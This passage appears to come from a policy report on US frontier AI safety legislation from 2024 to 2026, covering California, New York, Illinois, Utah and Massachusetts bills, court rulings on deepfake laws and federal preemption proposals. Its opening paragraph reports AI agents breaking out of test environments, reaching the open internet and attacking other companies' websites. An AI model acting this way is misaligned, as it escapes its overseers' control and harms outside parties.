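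On 18 September, a week after the signing, Newsom went much further and ordered state agencies to recommend new legislation. By then, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' websites, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that several items in the order came from the bill he had vetoed, including outside evaluation and a "kill switch" for shutting down a model in an emergency. Newsom also wanted companies to report loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones.

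The agencies' proposals, published on 18 November, are in some ways stronger than SB 1047. The state would set baseline standards for all AI developers, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models, whereas the new plan would let the state order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Applying standards to every developer would at least address Newsom's objection that SB 1047 overlooked small models.

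Newsom's change of mind looks like good evidence for the explanation based on visible harm, because he had asked for demonstrable risks in 2024 and two years later there were some. But the companies' positions and his own had also changed. Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they would commit to outside monitoring, and frontier developers were already working on shutdown tools, so Newsom was taking up ideas that two of the most important developers no longer opposed. Curi describes him as a presumptive presidential candidate, and a governor about to leave office has less reason to put his state's technology industry ahead of alarmed voters elsewhere.

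The proposals need legislation, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on the legislation once he takes office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

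## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

Newsom stopped SB 1047's conditional ban on releasing models with a public veto. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York removed a similar ban from the RAISE Act without a veto, and Illinois legislators wrote SB 315 without such a ban.

### Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 but did not send it to Hochul until 9 December. In the meantime, California enacted SB 53, which gave her an alternative. She opened negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with wording nearly identical to SB 53's, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*. She treated the proposal as her best offer, but the sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, could not accept it, and the talks stalled.

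The Senate had passed the bill 58 to 1, but the vote gave the sponsors little leverage. If Hochul had done nothing by the end of the year, the bill would have died by pocket veto, as Andrews notes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Refusing her terms could have left New York with no frontier AI law.

The sponsors did win some concessions. Hochul's draft required companies to report a safety incident within 15 days, and only once it had definitely happened. The final terms require them to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred. Legislators also secured a new state office to oversee developers and a requirement for more detailed safety plans.

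The final law dropped the conditional release ban and the rule that selected companies by their spending on computation. Route Fifty points out that the spending rule would also have covered Chinese companies, which generally earn less than American ones. Gounardes still called the result the strongest law in the country. Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", though some in the industry had claimed it was.

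In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), Hochul objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She presented the agreed changes as clarifications, including standardised criteria for safety frameworks and the 72-hour deadline.

Hochul's complaint has some merit when applied to the release ban, since the legislature had not said how much risk was unreasonable. But the replacement is hardly more specific, because it lets each company decide that for itself. The 72-hour deadline was already in the bill the legislature passed. Hochul does not mention the release ban in the passage Berman and Oberfield quote.

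Berman and Oberfield, lawyers at a New York firm, give the plainer explanation that technology companies pressed their views aggressively and the governor was more accommodating to them. Gounardes complained that technology and venture capital firms had tried to "literally write their own AI safety laws". After the signing, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law, and Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for the city's technology companies, welcomed its alignment with California's.

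Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* lists an annual audit and whistleblower protections among the provisions that Hochul's rewrite removed, but neither was in the text that the legislature passed in June. Legislators had dropped outside evaluation before the floor vote. That counts against the theory that frontier bills lose their strong clauses only when they reach a governor with an industry to protect, although the release ban did survive until the bill reached Hochul.

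Earlier that December, Hochul had signed two narrow bills, one on undisclosed deepfakes in advertisements and the other on the use of dead people's names and likenesses to sell products. Like Newsom in September 2024, she approved restrictions on particular uses of AI within weeks of removing a limit on the release of frontier models.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

By the time Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan, and a super PAC called Leading the Future had announced that it would try to stop him. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future's founders included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that they launched it in August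 2025 with more than $100 million. The group called the original RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the race for AI leadership.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Super PACs that favour stricter regulation, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported that Lasher led Bores by 39% to 35% with 85% of ballots counted.

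The result is a poor measure of what the industry's money achieved. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself, and he promised on election night not to take direction from either AI company. He was also the favourite, and a super PAC funded by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Together with Leading the Future's spending, that made $18 million against Bores, compared with $19 million for him, so neither side had much of a financial advantage.

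The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future made him famous (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Calvin is not a neutral observer, and the $19 million spent on Bores's behalf could also explain much of his rise.

Bores was more worried about other politicians, and warned that the spending would deter them from regulating AI, according to Newsday. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, described the purpose in similar terms to Rogelberg. In his view, Leading the Future wanted politicians to know that it would target anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input, while the Anthropic-backed group wanted them to know that it would support them.

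Election results can't show whether that worked, because there is no record when a legislator decides not to introduce a bill. The Illinois legislature did pass SB 315 about four weeks before the primary, when the attacks on Bores were well under way. But OpenAI supported SB 315, so legislators who voted for it had less to fear than Bores did.

The campaign only partly fits the theory that a few firms with a lot to lose will outspend a public that barely notices. Voters did give little attention to AI, which ranked 29th of 39 issues in a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cites. But one of the companies that frontier laws regulate helped fund the other side.

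### Two earlier bills in Illinois

A month before SB 315 took its final form, OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing bills in Illinois. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes both bills.

OpenAI's preferred bill, SB 3444, would have protected a frontier developer with a published safety plan from liability when its model caused 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have covered harm from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but not harm the developer caused intentionally or recklessly. For example, a developer might carelessly skip an important test, and its model might then help someone make a nerve agent that kills 200 people. If a court found the developer careless but not reckless, the victims' families could not have recovered anything from it.

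OpenAI defended the approach as a way to reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind is usually legally irrelevant when the activity is highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get "near total protection" in return for a very weak requirement. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

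Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would have required public plans on safety and child protection, set up a system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

By May both OpenAI and Anthropic had shifted their support to SB 315, which has neither OpenAI's liability shield nor Anthropic's child protection provisions. Leaving these out removed the main subject of the companies' dispute. An amendment clarified that SB 315 creates no civil liability, which apparently leaves injured people with whatever rights to sue they already had.

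Lawmakers announced the new text on 13 May as part of a package of eight bills, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, and the House approved it two weeks later. In between, the sponsors accepted requests from Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI, the state's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, had complained that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor. The amendments specified who may serve as one and postponed some duties from 2027 to 2028.

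### What had changed since 2024

In 2024, OpenAI told California that catastrophic risk was a matter for Congress. In April 2026, an OpenAI executive told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was still best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel", as Dougherty reported. OpenAI calls this strategy reverse federalism. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, argues that states can build a national standard by passing matching laws, and that Congress can then adopt it.

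For a company that sells the same model everywhere, a third state law costs much less to comply with if it follows the pattern of the first two. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US market for AI, so a developer could hardly avoid their rules. Gizmodo's *OpenAI wants to rewrite its Washington playbook with reverse federalism strategy* describes the plan more critically, as lobbying state by state to make the patchwork of state laws as favourable as possible, though both descriptions can be true.

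Anthropic's letter about SB 1047 had been hesitant, but the company now wanted states to pass stricter laws until Congress passed its own. Its employees attended the signing of SB 315.

Legislators also had more evidence than in 2024, some of it from the developers. Scott Wisor of Secure AI testified that three leading companies had reported in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help build a biological weapon. Anthropic had also declined to release its Mythos model to the public because of its power as a cyberweapon. At the signing, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said the harms were no longer theoretical, citing a mass shooting inspired by AI and the use of AI systems to attack a municipal water utility.

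Didech's examples probably helped win votes, but they fit his law badly. Because SB 315 leaves out attacks by human hackers, its definition of catastrophic risk would probably not cover an attack on a water system by people using AI tools, or a shooting by someone encouraged by a chatbot.

The main difference between 2024 and 2026 was what the legislature asked for. SB 315 does not limit release. Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers had settled for what they thought was politically achievable. The law firm Akerman similarly describes disclosure and audits as familiar tools that rely on private experts rather than on knowledge the state may lack.

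Illinois does not fit well with the explanation that release bans failed because of governors of states with large AI industries. It has no leading developer, and Governor JB Pritzker never had the chance to accept or reject a ban. The governors of California and New York may still have influenced the outcome indirectly, because Illinois lawmakers wanted their law to match the other two, and by then neither state's final law contained a ban.

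Illinois already had some strict, narrow laws, including BIPA and a 2025 ban on AI therapy. Didech, the sponsor of SB 315, did not mention them in the remarks that Dougherty reports, which suggests that they may not have helped lead to the bill. He instead compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, which the government had made safer without banning.

### The trade groups' case against the audit

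SB 315 passed the House unanimously, but it had organised opponents, who concentrated on the audit requirement. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST*, Bos (2026) asked Pritzker on behalf of NetChoice to reject the whole bill or return it with the audit section struck out. Her main objection was that the bill requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards exist for frontier safety. Nobody licenses or certifies the auditors either. A company could therefore face a penalty of up to $3 million for failing to meet audit requirements that nobody yet knows how to meet.

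In *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), CCIA, another technology trade association, wanted Illinois to follow Virginia and order a study before it required anything. Virginia had just told a state agency to examine whether independent organisations could assess AI systems, whether objective measures of risk exist, and whether the state should license the assessors. CCIA also cited Connecticut as taking this approach. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) asked legislators to wait for results from California and New York.

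These groups were right that the profession does not exist yet. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) answers that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement will create demand for auditors and methods. It also points out that the audit is modest in scope. Checking whether a company kept its promises requires much less agreement about safety than deciding whether a model is safe.

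That reply holds only if the company's promises are definite. Several existing frameworks contain lines like the one NYU Stern quotes, "we may also solicit external expert input", and no auditor can find a company in breach of that. The larger problem with the audit may be that it is too easy to pass, a concern none of the trade groups raised in their letters to Illinois officials.

The audit duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, nevertheless told senators that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for firms with few lawyers or none. He argued that $500 million is "actually not that much money" at the rate AI is growing, but a company that cannot afford a lawyer is unlikely to have that much revenue.

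The objection that nobody had agreed on standards was much like one Newsom had raised against SB 1047. It carried less weight in Illinois, partly because an audit of promises demands less than a release ban, and partly because two of the companies facing the audit said they could accept it. In the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*, OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary praised the audits because they meant the state would not have to rely on companies' own assertions. The organised-opposition theory needs some refinement here, because several trade associations fought the bill and lost badly. The deciding factor was apparently whether the largest companies it targeted joined the opposition.

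### Utah's HB 286

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* counts only a handful of frontier bills per session, among thousands of state bills on AI. One of the few in a Republican state was Utah's HB 286, which would have required large AI companies to publish safety and child protection plans and would have protected employees who reported concerns.

The sponsor of Utah's HB 286, Representative Doug Fiefia, is a Republican, and a House committee approved the bill unanimously. On 12 February 2026 the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's agenda but gave no legal argument. Days later the House majority leader moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation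 bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

Utah News Dispatch's *White House blocks Utah AI bill* reported that bills on non-consensual deepfakes and companion chatbots kept advancing in the same session. Under the same federal pressure, the same legislators went ahead with restrictions on particular uses but dropped duties on frontier developers. HB 286 only required companies to publish plans and protect employees, so a release ban can't explain its failure.

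Fiefia had tried to present the bill as a child safety measure. In the floor debate, he said that a teenager had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life after the developer rushed the product out without following its own safety procedures. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) noted that the White House had said it would not target state laws protecting children, but HB 286 still failed. Opponents can recognise a frontier bill by the companies it covers, however its sponsors present it.

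Federal opposition had less effect on Democrats. Asked about President Trump's order against state AI laws, the Illinois Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, replied, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Fiefia did not obviously lose voters' support either. He criticised AI super PACs during his campaign for the Utah Senate and won his race in June.

### A first step or a ceiling

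Iwry asked whether laws like SB 315 would become "a springboard" to stronger rules or make modest ones the long-term norm. There is some evidence that the rules are tightening, since Illinois adopted New York's 72-hour deadline instead of California's 15 days and then added the audit. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that Illinois will also let companies comply through a federal standard, but only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous. Congress could still override the state law.

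The same law also gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models, so Chicago cannot pass a stricter ordinance of the kind New York City and Portland passed on biometrics. California also prevents its cities from regulating these models.

Industry groups have tended to treat the latest law as the limit for regulation, so their limit has shifted over time. In December 2025, according to Bores, some companies were presenting SB 53 as the limit. In May 2026, Kudon objected to the Illinois audit because it departed from the framework that California and New York shared. By July, Lehane was listing independent audits among the essential elements of a national standard and warning states against "policy creep" beyond it.

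In July the Massachusetts Senate voted to require large developers to hire outside evaluators at least once every 120 days. The evaluators would judge how dangerous the models are, regardless of what the developer's own framework permits. Under the bill, *Senate No. 3224*, they would consider each type of catastrophic risk, the company's safeguards, and how far its models can automate AI research. Developers would also undergo a yearly compliance review like the one in Illinois.

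Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country, according to Ryan (2026) in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that OpenAI and Google oppose it. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly check of a car's brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. He also warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that defenders need. The Senate text gives a company up to 30 days after publishing a risk report to engage an evaluator, which suggests that a review could follow a release without delaying it.

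OpenAI has become more willing to support state AI laws since 2024, but not all of them. Within about six weeks, it praised Illinois's law and opposed the Massachusetts proposal. The company accepts outside checks on whether it kept its promises, but wants the federal government, not the states, to lead on testing whether its models are dangerous.

Wisor told Dougherty that the next step after Illinois should be outside experts who assess the risks and judge when a model is ready for release. The Massachusetts proposal would have outside evaluators assess the risks, but not judge when a model is ready. The state could not use their findings to halt development, so even this proposal would not restore what California and New York removed.

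The bill would also not go as far as an earlier one from its sponsor, Senator Barry Finegold. That bill, as summarised by the Massachusetts Legislature, resembled SB 1047 in requiring a "killswitch" for the highest-risk models. None of these state proposals would ban companies outright from training frontier models or building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In November, California's agencies recommended the closest thing to such a ban, a power to cap the use of AI models to design their own successors.

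The Massachusetts provision may not survive. Senators passed it just after midnight on 24 July as part of a $575 million economic development package, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). Their votes are therefore weak evidence of how many of them wanted AI evaluations. The House had passed its own version 148 to 2 without any frontier provisions, and Governor Maura Healey's original proposal had none either.

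A committee of three senators, including Finegold, and three representatives has been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the talks were still going on in early December. The bill will die if the two chambers have not agreed by 5 January 2027.

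## Court rulings and federal pressure on state AI laws

A federal judge blocked most of AB 2839, California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes, 15 days after Newsom signed it. Federal judges have since struck down that law, its companion AB 2655 and a milder Hawaii law. The frontier laws are also at risk, because each of the main AI safety proposals in Congress in 2026 would override state rules for frontier developers.

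### Strict scrutiny, factual disclosure and Section 230

The First Amendment protects many false statements. When a law singles out speech for its subject or viewpoint, judges apply strict scrutiny, and few laws survive it. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it. A state can avoid this test by showing that its law covers only a traditional category of unprotected speech, such as defamation or fraud.

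Courts are more lenient toward laws that make businesses disclose facts about what they sell, such as calorie counts on menus. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a state may require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome.

Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, and it overrides conflicting state laws. Someone defamed in a video can sue the user who posted it but generally cannot sue the platform.

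### California's two election deepfake laws

California's AB 2655 required large platforms to block users' election deepfakes. Judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025 under Section 230, the federal law that bars treating platforms as the publisher of their users' posts. Deciding whether to remove a post is a publisher's role, so penalising a platform for the wrong decision treats it as the publisher. Mendez did not rule on free speech. States can still pursue the people who post fakes, but they have little power over the companies best placed to stop a fake from spreading. Section 230 less clearly protects a company whose own AI tool makes the image, because the law covers information provided by someone else.

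AB 2839 applied to people who distribute fakes, so Mendez had to decide whether it violated the First Amendment. He ruled on this in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). The plaintiffs were the satirical site Babylon Bee and two people who post political humour online. One of the two, Christopher Kohls, had made the doctored Harris video that Musk shared.

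Mendez found that the law discriminated by viewpoint as well as by subject. It punished deceptive content likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, but not content likely to help. A fake video of a candidate taking a bribe could therefore be illegal, while an equally convincing fake of her rescuing a child would be legal. The law also treated speakers differently by allowing candidates to post fakes of themselves, and broadcasters to show fakes, if they added a label.

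California compared AB 2839 to existing rules on defamation and fraud. Mendez replied that the law covered content merely "reasonably likely" to cause harm, including harm to a candidate's electoral prospects, which defamation law does not protect. Unlike fraud law, AB 2839 did not require that anyone relied on the falsehood or suffered an injury.

Applying strict scrutiny, Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections. *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* (Lyons, 2025) notes that the state had pointed to 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden and urged New Hampshire voters to stay away from the polls. But the law let anyone who received a fake sue, not only the candidate it portrayed. It exempted only labeled satire, and Mendez thought the label "would kill the joke". A label that met the formatting rules could fill a phone screen.

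Mendez also listed less restrictive ways to protect elections. The state could pay for public education or set up committees to answer false claims, and social media users were already correcting one another through crowd-sourced notes. Lyons, who approves of the ruling, thinks such private remedies are sounder. These remedies work better against a video that circulates for weeks than against a robocall. The New Hampshire calls went out two days before the vote, which left little time for a correction to reach the same people.

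The ruling went further than the October 2024 order. Mendez found that the law was unconstitutionally vague and that no part of it could be enforced separately. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

### Hawaii's labeling law

State laws usually allow election deepfakes that are labeled, so the Hawaii case matters to more states than the California one. Hawaii's Act 191 allowed deceptive campaign advertisements if they carried a disclaimer. It applied from the first working day of February in an election year until the general election, about nine months. Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down in January 2026, in another case brought by the Babylon Bee. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* reprints much of her reasoning.

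Like Mendez, Park refused to treat the law as a defamation law. It punished people for recklessly disregarding a risk of harm to a candidate, even if no harm followed. She also found that standard too vague, because speakers had to guess how an official would assess the risk.

The two sides' experts disagreed about whether corrections work. Hawaii's expert said deepfakes are realistic and memorable, and spread too fast for corrections to catch up. The Babylon Bee's expert answered that the same is true of written falsehoods, and cited research in which crowd-sourced fact-checks reduced the spread of misinformation. Park found corrections a workable alternative despite the conflicting evidence. Both experts thought teaching voters to recognise fakes would help, although Hawaii's noted that it would cost more than a ban. Park held that a state may not restrict speech to save money.

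Hawaii also conceded that much of what the act restricted was already unprotected defamation, which made it hard to explain why the state needed a new law. The state might have done better to argue that a defamation suit usually ends long after the election, but The Volokh Conspiracy's extracts don't include that argument.

Some of these defects are easy to fix. A legislature could let only the depicted candidate sue, as Washington does, or require proof of intent, as Michigan does. The reasoning about alternatives is harder to answer, since almost any state could spend more on voter education. If higher courts adopt that reasoning, few election deepfake laws would survive. For now, these decisions do not bind judges in other cases, because they come from trial judges.

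### Minnesota, Montana and Maryland

Minnesota's election deepfake law survived its first challenge without a ruling on whether it is constitutional. In January 2025 a federal judge declined to suspend the law because Kohls's labeled parodies fell outside it and a state legislator who had joined his suit had waited too long to request the suspension. X filed its own challenge that April. A federal court has blocked parts of Montana's law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

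Legislators have kept passing such laws anyway. Maryland enacted its law, which forbids even labeled fakes, after both the California and Hawaii rulings. Mendez had cited *Grimmett v. Freeman*, a 2023 decision against a law on "derogatory reports" about candidates. Federal judges in Maryland have to follow that decision because it came from the appeals court that covers the state. Maryland's ban suggests that fear of litigation did not strongly influence what legislators wrote.

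Lopsided votes have not protected narrow laws either, since Minnesota's act on nudification technology is on hold despite passing almost unanimously.

### Whether duties to publish are safer

Transparency requirements look safer than bans because states can defend them under the lenient *Zauderer* test. But that test applies only to factual and uncontroversial statements, and the Ninth Circuit read it narrowly in two 2024 cases. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech, extremism and misinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled against a requirement that companies assess and report the risk of their online services exposing children to harmful material. The court applied strict scrutiny in both cases, reasoning that the state was making companies express opinions on disputed subjects.

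A safety framework contains opinions too, because SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and experts disagree about how to judge that risk. A developer could argue that California is forcing it to describe its product as potentially catastrophic. The state would answer that the framework concerns a product's hazards, as a drug maker's safety information does, and that the company chooses its own thresholds. The state probably has the better argument, since the two Ninth Circuit cases were about companies' judgments of other people's speech. Incident reports are easier to defend, because whether a model injured someone is a question of fact.

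California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, was the first transparency law that a major AI developer challenged in court. Elon Musk's xAI sued at the end of December 2025, days before the law took effect. It argued that the summaries would reveal trade secrets and that requiring them was compelled speech. The trade secret argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets.

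A conditional release ban would not compel speech, but a developer might argue that releasing a model is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is unclear whether the same reasoning would apply to a model's weights, because they are long lists of numbers that nobody reads as text.

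The other constitutional objection is that one state's rules burden commerce in the rest of the country. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The frontier laws treat local and out-of-state developers alike, and publishing a document costs about the same however many states require it. A ban on releasing a model would be more vulnerable to this objection, especially if it applied to releases outside the state.

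### The moratorium, the executive order and Colorado

In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Critics in both parties, including Republican governors, had raised concerns about child safety and states' rights, according to Addicting Info. That November, Republicans were again promoting language to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

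President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, without an act of Congress. The order cannot itself override state law, because only the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and rules made under them can, so it relies on lawsuits and funding. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers burdensome. It also threatens to withhold some federal broadband funds from states with such laws. ABC News reported that the White House said it would spare laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. Those exemptions cover many of the deepfake and biometric laws but do not cover the frontier laws as a category.

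The administration's first court challenge was to a different kind of law, Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required companies to assess and manage the risk that AI systems would discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. According to Addicting Info, the department argued that companies would have to consider people's race, sex and religion to comply, violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

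On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's original act, based mainly on notice. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Industry had criticised the original act from the start, and the state had already delayed it, so the lawsuit does not fully explain the change.

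In July the Federal Trade Commission also proposed a policy statement declaring that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

Federal pressure is consistent with the retreats in Colorado and Utah, but it does not explain why California lost its release ban, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 nine months before the Senate voted on the moratorium. Its effect in New York is harder to judge. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, but her proposed rewrite copied a California law from September, before the order. Illinois added its audit requirement after the order, which suggests that federal pressure did not deter its legislature.

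### Two House proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

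According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), the draft would displace California's AB 2013 and part of its SB 942, the law on marking AI-generated content. It would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, replacing them with similar federal duties that state attorneys general could help enforce. But Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three frontier laws.

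Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current minimum for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". He wanted states to remain free to respond to new harms while Congress stalled.

Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Its preemption would not expire after three years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the three state frontier laws as targets, although a state could argue that existing duties are not "new".

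In exchange, the bill would restore several things the states had given up:

- **Start-ups.** A company that had spent $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over three years would have the main duties. Under the state laws, it would escape most of them if its annual revenue was no more than $500 million.
- **Stolen models.** A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt.
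- **Human hackers.** Catastrophic risk would include a model's help in developing a cyber weapon, not only attacks that the model carries out itself.
- **Independent judgment.** The largest developers would need a licensed outside organisation to assess whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The preemption clause also has an odd gap. It covers disclosure rules, audits and incident reports, and a plain ban on releasing dangerous models is none of these. Read literally, the clause would displace SB 53 but might not displace a revived version of SB 1047's much stricter release ban. A court could still find that such a ban conflicted with the rest of the federal law.

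### A federal power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines that as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the secretary could arguably act on a risk that exists now even if the harm might be years away.

If the secretary serves a provisional order suspending a model on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days, until 15 April. If the secretary issues a final order that day, it lasts 90 days, until 14 July, and can continue only if the secretary makes a new finding. The developer generally cannot ask a court to review the suspension until the final order, so the model could stay off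 the market for six weeks without ordinary judicial review. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

SB 1047's release ban would have applied without an order from the state. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may release a model until the secretary orders otherwise. But an order could also halt training, which SB 1047's ban did not cover.

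Senate negotiators discussed similar terms in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a draft bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

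The federal government had already used such a power by then. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June. It did so through export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had called for voluntary government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the analysis describes the result as licensing in practice.

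No state had a comparable power, because the enacted frontier laws let attorneys general seek only fines for unsafe releases. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models involved none of the findings, time limits or hearings that the proposed FRONTIER Act sets out. The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use export controls for other reasons.

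### Which state laws would survive

The federal measures would displace different numbers of state laws, but most deepfake laws would survive both House bills because those laws regulate how people use AI. Tennessee's criminal ban on producing software designed to make sexual deepfakes is less certain to survive the June draft, since it could count as regulating AI development. BIPA should survive both bills because they preserve general privacy laws.

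| Federal measure | State frontier laws | Deepfake laws | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Remain in force unless a court blocks them | Remain in force unless a court blocks them | Remains in force unless a court blocks it |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Replaced by federal duties, with preemption for three years | Mostly spared | Displaced for three years |
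| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Main duties displaced, with no end date | Spared | Apparently spared, as it does not concern catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Displaced | Unclear without a text | Unclear without a text |

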